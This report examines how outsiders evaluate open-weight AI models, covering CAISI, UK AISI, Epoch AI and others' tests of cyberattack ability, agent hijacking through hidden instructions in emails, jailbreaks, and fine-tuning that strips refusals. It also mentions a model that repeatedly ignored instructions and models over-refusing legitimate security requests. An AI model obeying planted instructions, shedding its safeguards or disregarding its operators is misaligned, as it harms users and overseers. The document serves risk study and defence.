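Suppose an evaluator tests a model's knowledge of handling viruses with 100 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Through the provider's interface, the model answers 46 correctly and 14 wrongly and refuses the other 40. The evaluator could report 46%, or exclude the refusals and report 46 out of 60, about 77%. The second figure assumes that the model would have answered the refused questions as accurately as the others, which the evaluator cannot check through the interface.

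The evaluator then runs the same questions on the downloaded weights, without the provider's filter or hidden instructions. The model answers 68 correctly and 22 wrongly, and refuses 10. If the interface runs the same version, about 30 of the earlier refusals came from something outside the model. For the 10 questions it still refuses, the evaluator compares the probabilities the model gives the four options. The correct option is the most probable in 7 cases, whereas guessing would get two or three right. The model therefore appears to know about 75 of the 100 answers, so the assumption behind the 77% figure was roughly right.

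| Doubt | Interface | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model or a filter refuse? | Remains | Removed |
| Can others retest the same version? | Remains | Removed, if they keep the file |
| Does the model know answers that it withheld? | Remains | Reduced |
| What would a customer of the official product get? | Removed, for that day | Remains |
| Did the evaluator set the model up wrongly? | Mostly removed | Remains |
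| Did the training data include the questions? | Remains | Remains |

Testing through the interface better shows what the provider's own customers will encounter. It also avoids some technical mistakes, because the provider has already set the model up. A complete assessment of an open-weight model would test both the interface and the weights, since some people will use the provider's service and others will run a copy. CAISI warns that tests through an API may give different results from its own, especially for security and safeguards.

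### How researchers use open models

Miller and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) provide the best count of what researchers do with weights. They reviewed the most-cited papers whose title or abstract named one of eight families of open models, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Of 557 papers from 2019 to 2024, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights (242 without duplicates). For comparison, they found 137 papers that used closed models (135 without duplicates).

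Researchers most often used the weights to train a model further on a specific task, which they did in 67% of the 258 papers. They examined the model's internals in 27% and compressed the model to run on less hardware in 27%. They modified the model in other ways in 16%, expanded its general knowledge with large amounts of new text in 8%, and combined models in 8%. Three papers tested how models ran on different hardware. Some papers are counted under several uses. The papers on closed models used prompting almost exclusively, which means sending inputs and studying outputs. Only eight trained a closed model further, and the CSET team had to search for those specifically.

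Several of these papers directly concern safety. In one, researchers in Singapore identified the internal layers of Llama-2 and Mistral models that matter most for safety, then edited those layers to make the models resist prompts designed to get past their refusals. They could not have inspected or edited the layers through an interface.

The study shows what weights make possible more clearly than how often researchers need them. Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted an open model, so the percentages do not describe all research on open models. Their sample also comes mostly from computer science, and many of the papers aim to make models more capable or cheaper to run, so it is weak evidence of how often outsiders use weights to look for danger. Most of the models had between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, small enough to run on one or a few graphics processors.

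### What the weights do not provide

The largest open models need far more hardware than smaller ones. A model with 1 trillion parameters, such as Mistral Large 4, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Nvidia's H200, one of the processors that CAISI used, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill more than seven of them. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the memory needed.

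Many large models use only part of their network for each word fragment, which reduces computation more than memory use. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page lists 896 "experts", or specialised sections of the network, of which the model uses 16 for each fragment. A server normally still has to keep all 896 in memory.

Full retraining is harder still, because a common method stores about 16 bytes for each parameter. A trillion-parameter model would need 16,000 gigabytes, or at least 114 H200 GPUs. Methods that adjust only a small fraction of the weights avoid most of this memory use, but an evaluator who relies on them may underestimate what a well-funded user could achieve.

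Shared facilities help with some of these costs. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and its European counterpart let researchers study the internal states of widely used open models for free. Commercial hosts rent out open models cheaply, but evaluators who use them are again testing through someone else's interface, and hosts may run the same model differently. Even government institutes sometimes test open models through an interface. UK AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro through an API, although its weights were public by the time the results appeared (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*).

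More hardware cannot make up for missing documentation. Without records of earlier tests, an evaluator may repeat the provider's work or miss a weakness that the provider knows about. A commissioned evaluator can at least ask the provider. OpenAI, for example, once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, although such an assurance is much weaker evidence than the results themselves.

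Weights also contain no record of what people do with a model. A provider that runs its own service can observe how customers use it, but neither the provider nor an outsider can observe how people use private copies. When CAISI assessed the adoption of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, it relied on Hugging Face download counts, which are weak evidence of actual use. In the first month after release, the model was downloaded 10% as often as DeepSeek R1 had been.

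Outsiders cannot download the weights until the provider publishes them. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, when it was available only as a hosted service. Because of the way it was hosted, they ran only some of their cyber tests and estimated its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the estimate was less certain than those for other models. UK AISI planned to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as other open models once the weights were public.

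Testing through an interface before the weights are released can still provide some warning, if evaluators work quickly and the provider is willing to wait for them. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) appeared on 8 December, after the weights were public.

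## How is an outside evaluation carried out, and what have the main ones found?

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is a useful example because CAISI described each step of its method. The report is dated 8 July 2026, about three weeks after Z.ai released the model on 16 June. CAISI could download the weights from Hugging Face and needed nothing from Z.ai.

### How CAISI set up GLM-5.2

CAISI ran a lower-precision version of GLM-5.2 in a format called FP8, which stores each weight in one byte instead of the original's two. CAISI inferred from a marketplace listing that Z.ai serves this version to its customers. CAISI also used Z.ai's recommended settings, including those for how much text the model can take in, how random its choice of words is and how long it reasons before answering.

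CAISI checked its set-up by comparing its scores with those Z.ai had published for GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. The scores matched, which suggested that the set-up was sound and that compression had done little damage. The check was limited because both tests consist of short questions with short answers, so they would not reveal a fault that appears only in long tasks. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test that does use long tasks, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, which it attributes to differences in instructions, tools and computing budget.

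In the longer tasks, the model worked as an agent, using software tools over many steps. CAISI gave every model the same tools and a fixed budget of tokens. Because an agent rereads much of the same text at every step, CAISI counted output tokens in full, new input tokens at 23% and all input tokens, including repeats, at 2%. For example, an agent that writes 500,000 tokens and reads 10 million, of which 1 million are new, uses 500,000 + 230,000 + 200,000 = 930,000 weighted tokens. The limit was 1 million in two of the tests.

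For the safeguard and security tests, CAISI turned the American models' filters back on to match the versions the public uses. It added no filters to GLM-5.2, to match a downloaded copy. All the models kept the refusals they had learned in training, and CAISI did not test any version with those refusals removed.

### What GLM-5.2 scored

The table gives CAISI's results as percentages. The ± figures are probably standard errors, since CAISI's charts use standard errors. As a rough rule, two scores differ clearly if the gap between them is at least three times the larger error.

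| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Best US closed model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks from known flaws in browser software | 21.4 ± 0.9 | Not tested | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (estimated) | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| PortBench (private) | Rewrite programs in another language | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
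| FrontierScience | Answer science olympiad problems | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 73.5 ± 3.1 | 83.0 ± 2.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Solve competition mathematics | 95.5 ± 1.4 | 96.4 ± 1.3 | 97.7 ± 1.0 |
| SMT 2025 | Solve competition mathematics | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 98.7 ± 0.7 |

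GLM-5.2 was far behind the best American models on cyber and software tasks, but close to them on science questions and mathematics. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

The mathematics scores are weak evidence of which model is better. All five models that CAISI compared scored between 95% and 100%, and the best and worst differed by no more than four points on any test. Z.ai recommends a prompt for GLM-5.2 that asks the model to give its explanation, final answer and confidence in a set format. The model's scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. If CAISI had left the prompt out and the other models' scores had stayed the same, GLM-5.2 would have come last on all three tests. The prompt may have raised scores by making the final answer easier to grade, rather than by improving the model's mathematics.

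### Z.ai's claim about coding

Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks and placed its ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when the models used a similar number of tokens. CAISI partly agreed, judging GLM-5.2 to be probably the strongest open-weight model for coding if coding includes cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were too close to separate on the two software engineering tests, so GLM-5.2's lead seems to come from its cyber results.

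The results gave less support to the comparison with Anthropic's models. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8. Even Opus 4.6, which is older than both models Z.ai named, had scored 60% in an earlier CAISI evaluation. On the public benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, GLM-5.2 came much closer to Opus 4.6, scoring about 75% against 79%.

A provider can train a model, deliberately or by accident, on the tasks in a public test or on very similar ones. It can't do this with PortBench, because CAISI wrote the tasks and keeps them private. This could explain why GLM-5.2 did so much worse on PortBench, but the model may also just be bad at rewriting whole programs. CAISI's results don't settle which explanation is right, and outsiders can't examine the private tasks to find out. The results do show that Z.ai's claim doesn't hold for coding in general.

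### Where Z.ai had published nothing

CAISI's report added the most on cyber capabilities, agent security and safeguards, because Z.ai reported no results for GLM-5.2 in those areas.

Companies that let a model read their email or documents risk agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in a message to get the agent to follow them. To test for this, CAISI built a simulated office and tried 31 publicly known attacks through emails, calendar events and documents. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to devise new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more of these than other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed models. This second result is weaker evidence because it comes from one type of attack with one goal.

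CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards had mixed results. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. It still refused most of them when CAISI added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals, chosen as the most effective of 30 public ones it had tried. But the model refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks when CAISI didn't say that the purpose was harmful. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive-cyber tasks, which is consistent with CAISI's results if those tasks were also not openly malicious. Criminals have no reason to reveal their purpose, so the ten tasks are probably the better guide to what the refusals would prevent.

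On sensitive biological questions, GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. A detailed wrong answer would count as a worse safeguard failure than a brief correct one. CAISI treats all these safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested the model only with prompts.

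### CAISI's reports on earlier Chinese models

The GLM-5.2 assessment belongs to a CAISI series that began in September 2025 with a report on three DeepSeek models: R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1. Most of the reports include SWE-Bench Verified, and scores on it have risen quickly. R1, from January 2025, scored 25%, R1-0528 scored 45% and V3.1 scored 55%. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking reached 56% in November 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro 74% in April 2026 and GLM-5.2 75% in June. CAISI may have changed its set-up between reports, so small differences mean little, but such changes are unlikely to explain a rise of 50 points.

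In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI (2025) also asked politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured how far the answers matched the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. The answers matched about 26% of these points in Chinese, 7% in English, and fewer still in Spanish and Arabic, so testing only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro led to a dispute similar to the one over GLM-5.2's coding. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was roughly level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. The difference came mainly from tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On one of them, a restricted set of abstract reasoning puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%.

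Anyone, including a government, can make a model look good or bad by choosing tests after seeing the results. CAISI reduced this risk by committing to its list of tests before it knew the scores, but the list still reflects its judgment about which abilities matter. In both cases, the provider's figures could be accurate for the tests it chose even though the model did worse on tests chosen by others.

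CAISI also found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven tests where it could compare the two.

### Kimi K3 in a simulated network

UK AISI has concentrated on cyberattacks and tests models in two ways. Its narrow tasks each require a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Its cyber ranges are simulated computer networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack.

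UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports both kinds of test for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6. In a range called "The Last Ones", it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 of 32 and then stalled, which left it level with the older Opus 4.5. UK AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. It considers the range results weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to bring out their full ability.

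"The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. UK AISI and CAISI used it again in July 2026 for their joint test of Kimi K3. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes published their results on 23 July, which gave people considering downloading the model a few days' notice of what it could do.

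According to the assessment on CAISI's website, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so the other nine must have ended at about step 15 on average. That one success shows that the model can complete the attack, but ten attempts give only a very rough measure of its reliability, and the true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The two most reliable closed models completed the attack in six and seven of their ten attempts.

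The institutes also ran ExploitBench, on which Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress. Its most severe level is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The leading models reached that level in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. Kimi K3 reached it in none, so its 32% came entirely from partial progress.

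Real networks are harder to attack than "The Last Ones" in several ways, which the institutes list:

- Nobody defends the simulated network while the attack is going on, and it has no defensive software.
- The model loses nothing if it does something that would set off an alarm.
- The designers deliberately built in a route for the attack.
- The model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain.

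The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. This is a fair reading of the result. The finding is relevant despite the simplifications, because many small organisations probably have networks like that, but it is little evidence of how the model would perform against a bank with a full-time security team.

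### Kimi K3.1 Pro and harder networks

UK AISI's next major test addressed some of these objections. On 8 December 2026, UK AISI reported that Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences. No open-weight model had reached this level before. UK AISI treats Mythos 5 as representing the best closed-weight models of June 2026, though Anthropic now has a more capable model.

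The first new range has antivirus software on every machine and requires 23 steps. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed it in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Faisal. In the second range, the model starts outside the network and has to break in through a vulnerable website. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed this range once in ten attempts, and Mythos 5 came within two steps of the end. The third range has no built-in route and no known weakness. Neither model completed it in 12 attempts, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models completed it in every run they finished. Because there were so few attempts, UK AISI could not rule out modest differences between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5.

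Each successful run with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If failed runs cost about the same, an attacker who succeeded in three out of ten attempts would spend about $140 per success. That price would deter very few attackers. The new ranges still had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and two of the three still had a built-in route.

UK AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro through an interface, which probably made little difference to the main result. The model refused none of the tasks, so UK AISI did not need to modify it or get around its safeguards. The model's failures are less conclusive, because someone with the weights could train it further for this kind of work.

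When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said that it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). UK AISI's results show that the reduction was not enough to keep the model below the level of a leading closed model from June. A buyer who read only Moonshot's announcement might have expected much less of this ability. The results don't disprove Moonshot's claim, since the model might have been more dangerous without the change, and UK AISI did not test its ability to build exploits.

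### Several evaluators test GLM-5.3

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, attracted more outside testing than any other model discussed here, and Z.ai itself published more about it. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company announced scores for detecting software flaws, which it had not done for GLM-5.2 two months earlier. It also held the weights back for two weeks as part of a staged release. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 may have encouraged this, but Z.ai was also advertising a strength.

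The most concrete result comes from Epoch AI. Mozilla publishes the code of security fixes for its Firefox browser before the corrected version reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could use these fixes to build a working attack on each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took less than two days and about $1,000 of computing. The model worked without human help and used only information that was public when each version came out. The attacks targeted real software, which has about 200 million users, so the result does not depend on how realistic a simulated network is.

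The $1,000 figure leaves out most of what Epoch AI spent on the Firefox work, which came to more than $100,000, including early experiments and a realistic test environment. An attacker starting from nothing would have to do some of the same preparation, but would not have to repeat it for each new version. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues do not regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a more capable open model might succeed. The model never refused, but the researchers had described the work as a security exercise. They told Mozilla about a flaw that the attacks had exposed, and Mozilla fixed it in the 27 October release.

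Three other organisations tested GLM-5.3. In tests by the security firm Irregular, the model completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, found that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

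Anthropic, an American developer, compared GLM-5.3 with a model it had considered too dangerous for general release, and also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed these safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's own protected models. This result needs more caution than the others because Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose both the techniques and the comparison, but it is at least consistent with Epoch AI's findings.

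These percentages can't be combined or ranked, because each organisation used its own tasks and its own definition of success. But the organisations agree that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at cyberattacks for an open-weight model, and CAISI reached the same conclusion in September. Since the organisations have different interests and used different methods, an error in any one test would not change that conclusion much.

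### What the evaluations cover and neglect

The evaluations described here cover cyberattacks much better than any other risk. CAISI, UK AISI, Epoch AI, Irregular, Anthropic and Japan's institute all tested models' cyberattack abilities, using methods ranging from short puzzles to attacks on a real browser. One likely reason is that a computer can check whether an attack worked. Evaluators need experts or a laboratory to find out whether a model's advice would help someone grow a dangerous virus, and they may not be able to publish what they learn.

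| Risk area | What outside evaluators measured | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Skill in building attacks, solving puzzles and breaking into simulated networks | Networks with active defenders |
| Agent hijacking | Resistance to hidden instructions | A wider range of tasks and tools |
| Biological weapons | Whether the model answers sensitive questions, and in how much detail | Whether the answers are correct or would help anyone |
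| Chemical and nuclear weapons | General knowledge of chemistry and physics | Any test of misuse |
| Loss of human control | Irregular's finding that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions | Deception and deliberate underperformance |
| Political influence | Censorship in four languages | The power to persuade people |

The most serious gap in these evaluations is probably in biology. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on graduate-level science questions, some of them in biology, which suggests that it knows a great deal, and CAISI found that it answers sensitive questions more readily than American models do. Neither result shows whether an untrained person could use its help to do something dangerous. That would take an experiment comparing people who work with the model to people who work without it, and none of these evaluations included one. Epoch AI's list of its work on open-weight models includes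 studies of cyberattacks and of running models on ordinary computers, but none on biology.

Evaluators pay little attention to language outside the censorship tests. In 2025 CAISI's main results included MMMLU, a multilingual test of general knowledge. By 2026 it had moved MMMLU to a list of historical benchmarks without adding another multilingual test to replace it. CAISI does not mention language in its account of the safeguard tests on GLM-5.2, so readers can't tell whether the model would refuse the same requests in Chinese or Arabic. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers on politics varied greatly between languages, and refusals of dangerous requests might too.

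The evaluations also covered a narrow range of users. In the cyber tests the model acts alone, so the results are weak evidence of how much it would help a skilled criminal who corrects its mistakes, or a beginner who can't. Epoch AI deliberately imitated an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources, and no evaluator imitated a well-funded group that trains the model further for its own purposes. The evaluations also left out defenders, who Anthropic notes can use the same abilities to find and repair flaws. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether attackers or defenders gain more.

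Ordinary users are the largest group, and they learn the least from these evaluations. The institutes test the most capable new models, but most of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of small ones. A parent whose child uses a small model in a homework app will learn nothing from a test on simulated company networks. The same is true of many businesses. Airbnb, for example, uses customised versions of Qwen to serve its guests, but none of these evaluations tested a model after a company had adapted it.

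## How can risk be assessed when safeguards can be removed?

A refusal rate, the share of dangerous requests that a model declines, is a useful measure for a closed-weight model because users can reach only the version that the provider protects. An open-weight model's refusal rate applies only to users who leave the model unmodified. Most users probably do, but someone determined to misuse the model has a strong reason to weaken its refusals first.

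Tse and colleagues point out that some users also weaken refusals by accident, because further training on harmless, widely used data can erode a model's safeguards.

### Risk as released, after modification and on the margin

An assessor can estimate three different quantities:

- Risk as released is the harm people could do with the model exactly as the provider published it.
- Risk after modification is the harm they could do once somebody has weakened the refusals or trained the model further.
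- Marginal risk is the harm that the release would add to what people can already do with other models, search engines and books.

Suppose testers ask two new models, A and B, 200 dangerous technical questions, and experts judge which answers would help someone do harm. The testers then repeat the questions with versions of A and B that no longer refuse. They also know that the best open-weight model already available gives 140 such answers when it no longer refuses.

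| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions refused, as released | 196 | 40 |
| Helpful answers, as released | 3 | 16 |
| Helpful answers, refusals removed | 150 | 20 |
| Helpful answers added to what is available | 10 | 0 |

Model A refuses 98% of the questions and Model B only 20%, so A seems much safer from refusal rates alone. With refusals removed, A gives 150 helpful answers and B gives 20, because B knows little about the subject. A's marginal risk is fairly small, but only because another model is already almost as dangerous. The number of helpful answers is a crude measure of risk, which depends on how many people would try to cause harm and whether they could act on what they learned.

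### What tests of the released version can show

CAISI's safeguard results for GLM-5.2 are only a lower bound on how easily the model can be misused, because CAISI left its trained refusals in place. CAISI did use jailbreaks, but found that the best public ones often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, even when they were meant to draw out more. Someone using a version that no longer refuses would not need a jailbreak and would avoid this loss of detail.

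Open-weight models often refuse few requests for help with cyberattacks, so there are few refusals to remove. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested ten models on tasks that included proving that a software flaw exists and exploiting it. Five of the seven closed-weight models refused all of these requests. Of the three open-weight models, MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten times, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash five times and GLM-5.3 never. Testing the released versions of these models therefore gives a fairly good idea of what someone could misuse them to do without further training, but not of what further training might add.

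The same test showed that refusals don't always match the danger of a request. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93% of the lower-risk requests to prove a flaw but only 76% of the higher-risk ones. Defenders also need to prove that flaws exist to get them fixed, so a high refusal rate may partly measure how often a model refuses legitimate users.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

The best-known test of a modified model is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, published by Wallace and colleagues in August 2025. Other providers had relied on refusal rates for recent open-weight releases, which the team considered inadequate. The team made one version of the larger gpt-oss model that no longer refused harmful requests, and trained others further in biology or cyberattacks. It then compared these versions with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three Chinese open-weight models.

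The first version refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. On one biology test, a set of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The version with extra biology training scored above the approximate expert level of 20%. These results from a real model follow the same pattern as Model A's.

The other biology results were less alarming. Even after training to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, the model was worse at it than human experts. It did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and worse than o3 on the rest. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it was about level with o3 on average and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's R1-0528. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" threshold for biology, which a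 model reaches if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

Additional cyber training improved performance very little. The original model had never refused the cyber tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management or stopping too early. In the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve 75% of them.

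The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. They are a poor guide to current models, especially for cyberattacks, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's success in UK AISI's better-defended networks shows.

Few providers followed OpenAI's example at first. According to the Centre for Future Generations, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. Meanwhile, others published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards, as OpenAI had assumed someone would.

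### Apertus 1.5 and its outside evaluators

In 2026, Xu and colleagues, the Swiss team behind Apertus 1.5, made a version without refusals of each model they were considering for release. They tested these versions themselves and also gave them to external evaluators. The security company Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland examined the risk of cyberattacks. Spiez Laboratory, part of the Federal Office for Civil Protection, examined risks from chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, and the defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus assessed the overall risk. The evaluators did not have to make their own modified versions, and they could report problems while the team could still hold a model back.

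The modified models produced realistic-looking recipes for weapons. None of the recipes the team examined gave enough information to build a weapon at home, and none contained anything that was not already on the web. Orange Cyberdefense found the models of limited use for cyberattacks and well behind other common open-weight models. Xu and colleagues conclude that the family's main defence against misuse is its limited ability rather than its refusals. In support of this view, direct harmful requests to the smaller released model succeeded only 1.3% of the time, but requests that used human-written jailbreaks succeeded 31.5% of the time.

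The team keeps its detailed test criteria private because they could help someone misuse a model, and it shares its full review only on request. This precaution is reasonable, but most readers have to trust the team's judgment of what counts as useful information. The conclusion also applies only to fairly small models. A much more capable model could fill in the steps missing from their recipes.

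### Which attacker does a test imitate?

The two tests imitated very different attackers, so "safe after modification" means something different in each.

| | gpt-oss | Apertus 1.5, weapons tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Skilled in AI, with strong training infrastructure | Moderately sophisticated, working at home |
| Computing budget | Seven figures in US dollars | Not stated |
| Changes to the model | Refusals removed, then further training in a dangerous field | Refusals removed |
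| Outside the scenario | Training a comparable model from scratch | Making biological or nuclear weapons |

The Apertus team left biological and nuclear weapons out of its tests because making them requires specialised equipment or materials that are hard to obtain. It considers such tests important for frontier models but not a primary concern for a medium-sized one. The well-funded attacker that OpenAI assumes is a better choice for assessing a leading model, since a government or a large criminal group could have the money.

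An assessor should consider the most capable group that might share a modified model, not the typical criminal. Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. Few criminals can retrain a large model, but Tse and colleagues explain that one professional team can modify a model and publish it for ordinary users to download, so the modification has to be paid for only once. Ordinary users would still need expensive hardware to run the largest models, or a company willing to host them.

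A weak attempt at modification makes a model look safer than it is. Suppose a provider's testers raise a model's score on a dangerous task from 30% to 35%, while a better-equipped group could have raised it to 60%. The 35% is only a somewhat better lower bound than 30%, though the provider may call it the worst case. Tse and colleagues describe modified-model tests as giving tighter upper bounds on misuse, which is true only if the testers do at least as well as any real attacker would.

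OpenAI used its most effective training methods, which probably put it ahead of most attackers in 2025, but Wallace and colleagues list several ways in which its effort may have fallen short. The training data was small and left out some relevant skills, the tools were basic, and OpenAI did not try training the model on the documents it had filtered out. A provider that wants to release a model also has less reason than an attacker to keep trying after an early failure. The published weights stay the same while attackers' methods and tools improve, so an upper bound that was sound at release may be too low two years later.

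### Can safeguards survive modification?

Tests of modified models would matter less if a model's refusals, or its lack of dangerous knowledge, could survive further training. The most promising approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data before training begins. An attacker would then have to teach the model the subject, which is harder than getting it to stop refusing. According to Tse and colleagues, models trained on filtered data resist harmful retraining far better than models given protections after training, and perform no worse on unrelated tasks.

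The gpt-oss study seems to contradict this, but it is weak evidence against more thorough filtering. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of several kinds of biological data in the model's training, and gpt-oss still performed about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model without that reduction. However, a model can learn a great deal from half of the material. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Stephen Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works better when it covers a whole scientific field than when it covers a narrow topic or a general tendency such as toxicity. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, although it also discarded many harmless documents.

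Filtering has two important limits. A model trained without material on a dangerous subject can still answer questions about it if the user supplies a textbook or scientific paper, and many models can now search the web. Filtering is also hard to apply to cyberattacks, because much of the knowledge needed to attack software is also needed to write and defend it. Some developers have not yet adopted more targeted filtering. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering personal data and explicit content from the training data of Beam, the company's first open-weight model, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

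Other researchers try to protect a model after it has acquired dangerous knowledge. Some "unlearning" methods are meant to erase the knowledge, but Tse and colleagues report that they tend to hide it instead. Other methods train the model to resist later changes. Their developers often report that these defences withstand training on thousands of harmful examples. When other teams attack them, the best defences last only about several hundred training steps, as far as Casper and colleagues know. The more durable defences also tend to damage the model's general knowledge.

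*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes strengthening these defences by exposing a model to stronger attacks during training, while *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences erode as an attacker keeps training. Casper and colleagues expect that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards. If they are right, a defence can at best increase the effort needed to modify a model, and nobody yet knows whether it can do so enough to deter a serious attacker.

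Testing the safeguards is also an unsolved problem. People can change a model in many ways, and a safeguard that survives one kind of change may fail against another. Testing every combination would cost too much, and researchers have not worked out which tests are necessary. Without common standards, a provider could design a superficial safeguard that passes the few tests the provider expects. Tse and colleagues recommend that assessors report wider uncertainty about the remaining risk for open-weight models than for models behind a controlled interface.

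### The dispute over marginal risk

A model that is dangerous after modification may still add little to existing danger. In a discussion on the blog AI Snake Oil, one of the researchers who developed the idea of marginal risk for open models explained that "marginal" refers to a comparison with existing technology and does not mean that the risk is low. With this comparison, an assessor avoids blaming a new model for help that people could already get elsewhere. If Model A's 150 helpful answers were all available from an older model, keeping A off the market would deprive legitimate users of it and protect hardly anyone.

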